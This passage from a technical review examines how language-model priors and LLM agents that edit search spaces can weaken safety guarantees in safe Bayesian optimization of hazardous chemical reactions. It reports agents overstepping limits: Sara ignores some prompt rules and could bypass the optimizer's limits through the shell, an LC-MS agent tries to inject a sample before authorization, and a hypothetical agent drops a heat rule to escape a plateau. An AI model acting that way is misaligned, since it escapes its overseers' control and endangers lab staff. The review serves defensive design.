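The main drawback of a strict test is that it rejects many good experiments. How strict it is depends on $\beta_t$, which is about 4 when $B = 2$, $R = 0.5$, $\gamma_{t-1} = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The version of the theorem that Chang and colleagues use also makes the GP assume a noise variance slightly above 1, on a scale where the function's own prior variance is at most 1, so the GP learns slowly. If an experiment has a true margin of 1.5 on that scale, the laboratory would have to measure it about eight times before the surrogate alone could certify it as safe. New conditions would generally need even more data.

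When the test rejects all of the language model's suggestions, the optimizer must choose its own candidate from the safe set. BORA falls back on an ordinary BO step, which would not be enough for a hazardous reaction because it maximizes expected improvement without checking that the candidate is in the safe set. If the safe set contains nothing worth running, the campaign should stop until somebody verifies another starting experiment.

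Strict checking can also keep the search safe but stop it from making progress. Besides their safety guarantee, Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt eventually finds a nearly optimal experiment within the region it can safely reach. This second guarantee assumes that SafeOpt chooses experiments by its own selection rule, while the safety guarantee does not depend on who chooses them.

Suppose the flow reactor's safe set covers inlet temperatures from 25 to 40 °C and the best yield is at 70 °C. If a language model keeps suggesting 35 °C, every suggestion passes the test, but the experiments reveal little about temperatures above 40 °C, so the safe set may never grow. This is a realistic concern because Akke and colleagues found that language models search too close to past experiments. A model that keeps suggesting 70 °C would hinder the search less, because the test would reject each suggestion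 and SafeOpt could use those rounds to extend the safe set until it included 70 °C.

A simple remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the experiments, such as every second one, for SafeOpt's own choices. With a fixed kernel, the language model's experiments can only reduce the GP's uncertainty, so they don't undo SafeOpt's progress. If SafeOpt chooses every second experiment, the search would in the worst case take somewhat more than twice as long as SafeOpt alone, because the language model uses half the experiments and the confidence width grows slowly as the campaign gets longer. If the language model's suggestions are good, the search may still find a high yield much sooner.

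## Can a model's beliefs distort what the optimizer considers safe?

A language model's beliefs can distort what the optimizer considers safe if they enter the constraint surrogate, which predicts the safety margin. The published methods for supplying a prior mostly act on the objective instead. LGBO shifts the predicted yield, ChemBOMAS generates synthetic yields, and GOLLuM trains its kernel on yields.

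Extending these methods to safety could enlarge the small safe set at the start of a campaign, because a language model may contain a good deal of information about which mixtures overheat. The consequences would depend on how the surrogate incorporated that information.

### Shifting the predicted margin

Suppose the software applies LGBO's shift to the safety margin of the flow reactor. The language model names a region that it expects to stay cool, with a confidence $c$, and the predicted margin there rises by up to $c$ standard deviations. The uncertainty stays the same. Where the shift is largest, the safe-set rule becomes

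$$\mu_g(x) - (\beta - c)\,\sigma_g(x) \ge h.$$

The model's confidence is therefore subtracted directly from the safety factor. With $\beta = 2$ and $c = 1$, the unshifted prediction for an experiment on the boundary of the safe set is only one standard deviation above the limit instead of two. Under the unshifted GP, the chance of a violation rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. Without the shift, the optimizer would not yet run a mixture with a predicted margin of 10 K and a standard deviation of 8 K, because its lower bound is −6 K. The full shift raises the bound to 2 K, so the optimizer runs the mixture.

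A larger $\beta$ doesn't necessarily compensate for the shift. The earlier example with $B = 2$, $R = 0.5$, $\gamma_{t-1} = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$ gave a $\beta$ of about 3.95. Subtracting 1 leaves 2.95, but the formula requires at least 3.22 even for $\delta = 1$, so the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

The repair is to increase $\beta$ by $c$, the same correction that would extend LGBO's regret bound to changing preferences. This slows exploration. With $\beta = 3$, a candidate outside the preferred region with a predicted margin of 19 K and a standard deviation of 8 K has a lower bound of −5 K instead of 3 K, so it cannot be tested yet. Inside the region, the shift can at best cancel the effect of the wider interval. The repaired safe set therefore never contains an experiment that the original one lacked.

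A prior can legitimately enlarge the safe set only if someone can bound its error. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a prior mean from a simulator or earlier data as long as the true value lies within $B$ prior standard deviations of that mean everywhere. If a language model's predicted margins could be wrong by 60 K and the prior standard deviation is 20 K, $B$ must be at least 3. An engineer may be able to estimate the worst error of a reactor simulator, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a language model's guesses about a new reaction.

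### Invented measurements

Pseudo-data can do more damage than a bounded shift because they also reduce the uncertainty. Take a safety surrogate with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\beta = 2$, where the margin must be at least 0. Before any data, the lower bound is −2 everywhere. The software then adds one invented value of 0.5 as if an instrument had measured it:

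$$\mu = \frac{0.5}{1.01} = 0.495, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{1.01}} = 0.0995, \qquad \mu-2\sigma \approx 0.30.$$

The surrogate now classifies an untested experiment as safe. If one unit is 80 K, the invented value corresponds to a margin of 40 K, and the lower bound rises from −160 K to about 24 K.

A more realistic noise level helps only up to a point. The yield predictions that Han and colleagues used explained at most 20% of the variation. The same accuracy here would mean an error variance of about 0.8, which puts the lower bound at −1.06, so the optimizer would not yet run the experiment. But ChemBOMAS predicts a value for every untested experiment. If the GP treats the errors as independent, 14 predictions of 0.5 for nearly identical experiments are enough to raise the lower bound above zero. A language model that underestimates the heat of one mixture will probably underestimate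 it for similar mixtures too, so averaging the predictions doesn't remove the error.

One published method outside chemistry puts borrowed data into a safety surrogate. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune the antennas of a simulated mobile network while maintaining a minimum level of coverage. For each new antenna, their method, CoSBO, finds the antenna that behaves most like it and adds ten data points from that antenna to both the performance and safety surrogates. It gives these points less weight than real measurements of the new antenna. In one example, the borrowed points created three separate safe regions, which the optimizer then explored. SafeOpt alone could not have crossed the gaps between them.

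CoSBO found the best antenna tilt about seven iterations sooner than SafeOpt, but was only about as fast when the antennas were poorly matched. These results measure speed, so they don't show how often the borrowed data let an unsafe setting through. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) is more cautious with related tasks, because it allows for uncertainty about how strongly they are correlated.

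*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* considers constraints that contain an unobservable quantity, such as how a patient would have fared on the standard treatment. According to the paper, using a single predicted value can push violations above the target rate, so its method tests the predictor on real cases kept out of its training and uses the errors to bound each new prediction. A chemist could bound a language model's predicted margins in the same way, but a 99% bound would need at least 99 real measurements for this test. Those measurements would also have to resemble the new experiments, or the software would have to correct for the difference. Few campaigns have that much safety data at the start, when the language model's help would be most useful.

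Auxiliary data can also improve a surrogate without replacing measurements. *Gaussian Process Bandits with Paired Auxiliary Observations* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each measurement with an auxiliary one that is easier to obtain, and uses the correlation between their errors to reduce the noise. Its confidence bounds don't require the auxiliary average to resemble the objective. A language model's prediction would not help here, because the model makes it before the experiment, so it doesn't share the measurement's random error.

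### Starting experiments that nobody verified

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several constraints, proves safety by induction. The initial set of experiments is safe by definition, and if every experiment in the current safe set is safe, so is every experiment that the next round adds. If a language model supplied the initial set and nobody verified it, the proof has no base case, and the guarantee fails for the whole campaign.

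The practical damage depends on what the software does with the unverified experiment. If it runs the experiment, any violation happens immediately. In the version of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues describe, the experiment also remains in the safe set, because later rounds only add to the set. The algorithm could therefore select it again after a bad reading. (Its neighbors are in less danger if the confidence intervals are valid, since SafeOpt needs a lower bound above the limit to certify them.)

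Recording the language model's prediction as a measured result is worse. Suppose the model predicts that cooling will keep a mixture's peak temperature at 100 °C, and the software enters a margin of 100 K. With the reactor's prior standard deviation of 80 K, an experiment that has a correlation of 0.9 with this mixture gets a predicted margin of 90 K and a lower bound of 20 K. The experiment therefore runs, although nobody has measured the temperature of either mixture. It will produce a real measurement, but only after any accident has happened.

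A language model can still suggest where to start. The chemist can then check the suggestion with the adiabatic formula or a calorimeter, which measures the heat a reaction releases.

### Similar yields, different hazards

GOLLuM's training brings reactions with similar yields closer together, which is sensible for predicting yields but may be wrong for hazards. For example, the amide coupling additives HOBt and Oxyma can give similar yields, but dry HOBt can explode, and chemists introduced Oxyma as a safer replacement.

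Suppose a kernel trained on yields raises the correlation between two mixtures from 0.5 to 0.9. In the reactor example, if a verified experiment on the first mixture has a margin of 160 K, the lower bound on the second mixture's margin is then 74 K instead of −59 K. The optimizer may run the second mixture even if the two reagents have quite different hazards.

The features that make a representation good for finding high yields may increase this risk. Ranković and Schwaller compared 14 fixed representations of reactions and measured the GP's length scale, the distance over which the model treats outcomes as similar. A longer length scale relative to the average distance between reactions correlated strongly with better optimization (0.92). But in a safety surrogate, a longer length scale lets the optimizer certify experiments farther from each safe measurement. Castell Blasco and Bouton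 warn that this can lead to unsafe choices.

The safety surrogate therefore needs its own kernel, preferably based on properties related to the hazard, such as the heat of reaction. If the chemist can't say how similar two reagents are in this respect, the cautious choice is to model them separately and verify a starting experiment for each.

### Wrong kernels and norm bounds

A wrong kernel can make SafeOpt unsafe even without a language model. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* tested this on a synthetic function, using a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt aims for no violations, but the cumulative share of unsafe experiments was above 30% for a considerable part of the 50-round campaign. A separate test with the right kernel and a large enough norm bound produced no violations.

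The effect of wrong settings varies greatly between problems. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions and 10,000 datasets for each, then checked whether an interval with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. On average it failed for 27% of the datasets, but the standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points. A setting's success on one reaction is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports no violations by SafeOpt in simulations with 100 runs per experiment. This is encouraging but still compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

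*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that many researchers fix the GP's settings in advance, but that the right values are often unclear. Fixing the settings would prevent a language model from changing them during the campaign. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) instead computes a range of plausible settings from the data and derives an error bound that allows for all of them.

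The norm bound $B$ is harder to set, and an error in either direction causes problems, as *PACSBO* (2024) also notes. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues estimate the norm from data in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). Their program generates random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise, calculates their norms and takes a value near the top of the range as the estimate. With 130 functions, their theorem gives 99% confidence that the estimate is high enough with at least 95% probability.

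Estimating the norm from random functions replaces a guess with an assumption that may be just as hard to check. The true function's norm has to come from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. A reactor close to thermal runaway could easily change more sharply than any function the program generates. The theorem also still requires a safe starting set.

### Using beliefs only to add caution

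Tokmak and colleagues also use a neural network to estimate the norm, but it can only raise the final estimate, so their guarantee does not depend on the network being right. A language model could have the same role in a chemistry campaign. The software would compute the safe set from real measurements and then remove any experiment that the language model flags as dangerous. Every remaining experiment would still have passed the original test, so a false warning could exclude good experiments but not admit hazardous ones. Too many false warnings could stop the search, so a chemist should be able to review them.

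Pessimistic pseudo-data do not offer the same protection, because they still reduce the uncertainty. In the earlier example, halving the invented value to 0.25 gives a lower bound of about 0.05, so the untested experiment still passes.

LoSBO's safety test doesn't use the GP, so a language model could change the GP without making the experiments less safe. But the test relies on a Lipschitz constant, which the language model should not supply. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

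### When the prior concerns only yield

A prior on yield does not change the safe set if yield and safety have separate surrogates. Under strict safe BO, the prior only changes which experiment in the safe set runs next, so the safety guarantee still holds if the confidence bound is valid.

When $\beta$ is set to a convenient constant such as 2, the prior can still affect the number of violations. According to the GP, an experiment on the boundary of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, while one predicted to fall four standard deviations inside the limit has a chance of about 0.003%. If a prior favors vigorous conditions and leads the optimizer to choose 20 experiments on the boundary, the chance of at least one violation is 37%, assuming independence.

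The separation also disappears if the software optimizes and limits the same quantity, as the original SafeOpt does, because a prior on that quantity then changes the safety prediction directly. Similarly, if a surrogate models yield and temperature together, invented yields can change its temperature predictions.

Feasibility-weighted acquisition gives a yield prior more influence over safety. This approach remains common in constrained BO, according to *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* (2026) and *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026). Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, and the optimizer multiplies expected improvement by the probability of respecting the temperature limit. A language model then raises the predicted yield of a vigorous mixture by one standard deviation:

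| Candidate | Predicted yield (%) | Standard deviation | EI | Pr(limit met) | EI × Pr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Vigorous, no prior | 60 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Vigorous, with prior | 70 | 10 | 3.99 | 0.60 | 2.39 |

Adding the prior makes the optimizer switch from the mild mixture, which has a 1% chance of a violation, to the vigorous mixture, which has a 40% chance, even though the safety prediction has not changed.

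A prior that multiplies the acquisition function can also lead the optimizer to choose a riskier candidate. If two candidates have equal expected improvement but probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 of meeting the constraints, the optimizer will choose the riskier one if the prior favors it by a factor of more than 1.65. Karagözlü and colleagues use a prior that fades as results accumulate, so this added risk would be greatest at the start.

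Even an accurate yield prior can cause safety violations, because high-yield conditions often lie close to a safety limit. It may lead the optimizer toward unsafe conditions more reliably than random suggestions would. A prior that favors mild conditions would have the opposite effect. For a hazardous reaction, the software should remove every candidate outside the safe set before applying the yield prior, so that a higher predicted yield cannot compensate for a lower probability of being safe.

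## What happens when the language model writes or changes the search space?

When a language model writes or changes the search space, the optimizer can stay within every configured limit and still run a dangerous experiment. A final check compares each experiment with the declared limits, so it cannot detect errors in the limits themselves. The safety argument for final selection holds only if the limits cover the real hazard, and several recent systems use a language model to help set those limits.

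A language model that adds experiments to the search space can let in ones that the chemist had ruled out. Removing experiments doesn't carry this risk, though it can lower the best yield found.

### From a description to a search space

Reasoning BO starts from what Yang and colleagues call an Experiment Compass, a description of the goal and constraints in ordinary language. A language model converts this description into the structured search space that BO software needs. Yang and colleagues consider the usual search spaces too rigid for some problems and expect plain-language descriptions to help experts rule out infeasible regions early.

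They also warn that hallucinated suggestions can violate constraints and compromise safety, so they have the model choose from the optimizer's candidates in the later rounds. This does not address errors in the conversion, because all the candidates come from the converted search space. The published algorithm goes from the description to an overview of the experiment and then to the first samples, with no step for a person to approve the ranges.

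Suppose a chemist gives the flow reactor's two ranges and says that the temperature must stay below 200 °C. The model could apply that limit to the inlet temperature. Since the inlet never goes above 100 °C, the constraint would exclude nothing, and the optimizer could select 100 °C with 2 mol/L, at which the reactor could reach 267 °C. The configuration would still look complete because it contains both ranges and the number 200. One way to catch such errors is to test the software with a few experiments it should refuse before connecting it to any equipment.

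### Escaping a plateau

Limits can also change partway through a campaign. Suppose the heat rule $T_{\mathrm{in}} + 83.3\,c \le 200$ is in place, the yield has been stuck at 80% for ten experiments, and the chemist asks an agent to get the search moving again. The agent might reason that a higher concentration would speed up the reaction and raise the maximum from 2 to 3 mol/L. Or it might rewrite the program and omit the heat rule, perhaps because the new BO package accepts only ranges. The effects are very different:

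| Change | Share of the permitted space that could exceed 200 °C | Highest temperature that a permitted experiment could reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 °C |
| Maximum raised to 3 mol/L, heat rule kept | 0% | 200 °C |
| Heat rule omitted, ranges kept | 20% | 267 °C |
| Heat rule omitted, maximum raised to 3 mol/L | 48% | 350 °C |

Raising the maximum has little effect while the heat rule remains, because the rule still allows at most 2.1 mol/L, and allows that much only when the inlet is at 25 °C. Omitting the rule is much worse, and a chemist who looked only at the two ranges would not notice the omission. The optimizer works correctly in all four cases. If it predicts a better yield from hot, concentrated mixtures, it selects them. A final check that takes its limits from the same edited program would approve them too.

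A learned constraint gives some protection against a wider range, because a safe-set test excludes the new concentrations until the surrogate has enough data to predict that they are safe. But BO software often rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1. If the safety kernel has a fixed length scale of 0.3 on that scale, it corresponds to 0.54 mol/L for the original range and 0.84 mol/L for the wider one. Widening the range therefore loosens the safety test, since each safe measurement now counts as evidence about experiments 56% farther away. Fixing the length scale in physical units avoids this.

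### An agent that reconfigures the optimizer

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* describes a system designed to let the optimization problem change during a run. An agent, Sara, operates a BO program, lenz, by typing commands. Sara declares the search space at the start and can later change the ranges, constraints, objectives and acquisition function. Lenz stores the raw results separately from these settings, so no data are lost when the problem changes. Sara also makes the final selection and can accept, alter or ignore lenz's suggestions.

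If a command sets a range that extends outside the original search space, lenz returns an error. The reference sheet gives no such restriction for constraint commands.

In one demonstration on a simulated machine-learning problem, Sara first minimized a model's error while keeping the training computation at or below 500 petaFLOP. After about 20 evaluations, the user asked instead for the whole trade-off between error and computation from 200 to 700 petaFLOP. Sara made computation a second objective, replaced the old limit with the new range and changed the acquisition function. This was what the user wanted, and it also allowed settings between 500 and 700 petaFLOP that the old limit had excluded.

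In the flow reactor, turning the peak temperature limit into an objective to trade against yield would be a serious change. The optimizer would deliberately run some hot experiments, because the trade-off it has to map includes high temperatures.

The limits in lenz also restrict only what lenz suggests, not what runs, because Sara starts each experiment with its own shell command and then reports the result to lenz. With shell access, Sara could presumably also create a new study with wider ranges. Its prompt contains rules, such as asking the user before creating a study if the problem is underspecified, but Sara doesn't always follow its prompt. When told to reason separately about every trial, it ran trials in loops less often but didn't stop entirely, and the paper concludes that full enforcement would need restrictions in the software. A laboratory should not expect a safety instruction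 in a prompt to be more reliable.

Most of Sara's benefit may not require the ability to enlarge the search space. On the simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, its median final yield was 0.3 points below the optimum, compared with 7.4 for Ax. Sara rarely made lasting changes to the ranges on this task. When it had a description of the problem, it mostly requested suggestions from lenz within a temporary region or close to the best result so far, and both kinds of request only narrow the search.

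### La Agente Óptima in the laboratory

La Agente Óptima divides the work differently. In Müller and colleagues' system, one agent talks to the user and interprets the results, while a second writes the campaign program. A separate service called BO-MCP holds the optimizer's state and generates suggestions. The program repeats the loop with the same settings every time, so a constraint written into it still applies even if the agent loses it from memory during a long conversation. If the program omits a constraint, every round runs without it until somebody notices.

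The first agent can have the program revised and can also propose experiments directly. BO-MCP logs the actions in each campaign, which helps a chemist find out later when a limit changed. By default, though, an action still goes through if logging fails.

The flow-chemistry campaign optimized a light-driven reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group. The operator supplied files listing the reagents and the search space, and the agent built a seven-variable problem from them. The files allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the robot's description of its equipment showed the agent that the mounted lamp had only five settings, so the agent restricted the search to those.

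The agent chose six varied initial experiments. BO then selected 14 that balanced yield against resource use, and three more for yield alone after the operator changed the goal. The best yield was 58.8%. A human-directed BO campaign on the same robot had reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, or 63.9% for the same spending on consumables. The agent's campaign cost 13% less in total and used 39% as much starting material as the human-directed one.

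In the contact-angle campaign, the operator set an ethanol limit higher than the platform could guarantee. The operator asked for a mixture of ethanol, the detergent SDS and water that would give droplets a contact angle of 65°, and allowed 0 to 60% ethanol. When BO suggested 60%, the platform rejected it because it could guarantee only 50% with two stock solutions. The campaign program recorded the rejection as a contact angle of 180°, the worst possible result, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol.

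The operator then explained the hardware limit, and the agent cut the range to 50%. Soon afterwards, two measurements at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, failed because a backlight had shifted slightly. The program entered 180° for both. When the agent reviewed the data, it recognized that a failed measurement should count as missing. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid results, using a revised program that retried failed measurements instead of assigning them a value. The best angle improved from 68.6° to 68.1°, and the agent then chose a last experiment that gave 67.8°.

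The false readings had acted as a limit on ethanol that nobody had approved. Here they only wasted experiments, by steering the search away from good mixtures. In a safety surrogate, the same kind of error could make unsafe conditions look safe. If a program recorded a failed temperature reading as 0 °C, the surrogate would learn that those conditions had a margin of 200 K.

### Telling a smaller space from a safer one

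Software doesn't have to judge whether each edit is safe. It can let the agent write any limits it likes and apply them on top of the approved ones:

$$X_{\text{run}} = X_{\text{approved}} \cap X_{\text{agent}}.$$

An experiment may run only if it belongs to both the approved set and the agent's set. If the agent's version allows 3 mol/L and lacks the heat rule, the approved maximum concentration and the heat rule still apply. If the agent narrows the inlet temperature to 60–80 °C, the narrower range applies. The agent must not be able to edit the approved set, and the last check before an experiment is sent to the instrument must use that set.

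Narrowing can still exclude the best conditions. If the best yield is at 90 °C, a search confined to 60–80 °C will miss it, and the campaign may appear to have converged. The limits the agent sets should therefore be easy to lift, as in ChemBOMAS, which can return to parts of the space it set aside. Narrowing toward hot conditions also puts more experiments near the safety limit, where a learned constraint with a $\beta$ chosen for convenience fails more often.

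A change that shrinks the search space can still add new experiments. In one simulated campaign, Müller and colleagues had the agent design metal-organic frameworks for separating xenon from krypton. The original space combined three independent lists into 2,800 candidates, most of which could not be built, including half of the first 30 evaluated. The agent replaced this space with a list of 109 buildable candidates, and all 50 evaluations in the new space succeeded. However, the agent had also extended the list of connecting units from 10 to 19. The original space held only 60 buildable candidates of the type that the agent kept, so at least 49 of the 109 were new. That was harmless in a simulation, but in a laboratory each new connecting unit would need a hazard check.

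In another simulated campaign, an agent looking for organic laser molecules enlarged its search space openly. It began with 360 candidates and, after 16 results, expanded the list to 2,592 by adding fragments similar to those in the best molecules so far. This is a sensible way to look for better lasers, but reagents that perform alike can differ greatly in hazard, as HOBt and Oxyma showed. Müller and colleagues left the decision to expand with the operator.

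An agent can also enlarge the search space by changing a number inside a rule. The slope of the heat rule comes from the heat of reaction, 150 kJ/mol. If the agent found a value of 120 kJ/mol in a paper and updated the rule, the slope would fall from 83.3 to 66.7, and the maximum concentration at 100 °C would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 mol/L. If 150 kJ/mol were correct, a mixture at that concentration could reach 225 °C. The approved set therefore has to include the numbers inside each rule, along with the units and molar masses that the software uses to evaluate it.

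### Limits that the agent cannot rewrite

RoboChem-Flex, the flow-chemistry robot, has checks of this kind. A service called RoBridge runs on the robot's computer and accepts only one campaign at a time. It rejects requests that don't match the robot's current state and checks the proposed conditions against what the currently mounted equipment can do. Before any chemistry starts, a technician logged in on site must certify the layout of the vials, because software would struggle to detect that the wrong bottle is in a correctly numbered position.

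Editing the campaign program does not alter these checks, so they still work when the program is wrong. The contact-angle platform, for example, rejected 60% ethanol when the range in the program was wrong. But a capability check only tests whether the equipment can run an experiment, not whether the experiment is safe. If the heater can reach 100 °C and the pumps can deliver 2 mol/L, the mixture that could reach 267 °C would pass, so the chemist has to put the heat rule into the platform as well.

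In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that controls an LC-MS instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The agent drafts the limits of a campaign: the goal, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples it may measure. A researcher must approve these limits once and use a separate switch to allow the agent to act. The agent then chooses the measurements, while software on the laboratory server and the instrument's computer checks every request.

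The agent made 465 tool calls while measuring the products of a dye synthesis, and the checks refused or deferred 12. Three concerned the agent's authority. It tried once to inject a sample before the researcher had allowed it to act, and twice to start a campaign that already existed, which would have created a second set of limits. The other nine had practical causes, such as duplicate requests and a full queue. No request used an unapproved method or exceeded the allowed number of injections. This is good evidence that the checks worked on a real instrument, but it was not a severe test because the agent seldom tried to exceed its limits.

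About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 to 30 injections. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was written directly to the campaign record, without going through the approval step. Ten more injections could do little harm, but a heat rule stored in the same record could have been removed the same way. An approval system needs a convenient way to amend limits, or people will work around it.

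Allowing more measurements may also change how an agent searches. Liu and colleagues replayed the data with different limits on the number of injections. Under tight limits, the agent typically measured the best of the 28 samples at about its seventh injection. In the single run where it had enough injections for every sample, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at injection 21.

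People had prepared all the reactions by hand and stopped them before the agent measured anything, so the worst likely outcome was a wasted injection. Liu and colleagues say their checks do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous, and suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to do this before a person approves the limits. They also did not test the emergency stop during the campaign. It blocks new injections but lets a running one finish, which would be a poor design for an overheating reactor.

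### Why let a model edit the limits at all?

People also set search limits badly. The operator's ethanol range included mixtures the platform could not make, the light-intensity range included settings the lamp did not have, and the request for metal-organic frameworks led to a space full of impossible structures. The agent corrected the last two itself. Hur and Lee's proposed agent would also remove infeasible designs.

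A model might also notice a hazard the chemist has missed. If the reaction in the flow reactor gives off gas, a model that reads the description could point this out and propose a pressure limit. If the agent's limits can only remove experiments, the pressure limit can take effect at once, and the chemist can decide later whether to keep it. The corrections in Müller and colleagues' campaigns concerned equipment, data and buildable structures, so they are only indirect evidence that a model would recognize a chemical danger.

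Sometimes the search space should grow. The best contact angle came at the highest ethanol concentration the platform could make. Since the target seemed out of reach with these reagents, the agent recommended to the operator repeating the measurements and trying a different formulation. The operator could then judge the new reagents before anybody used them.

An agent asked to escape the plateau in the flow reactor could likewise report that the best yields lie along the heat limit and suggest measuring the heat of reaction or fitting a better-cooled tube. The chemist could relax the rule if the measurements justified it. With a learned constraint, the chemist would also have to review the norm bound or Lipschitz constant, since a value high enough for the original space may be too low for the larger one.
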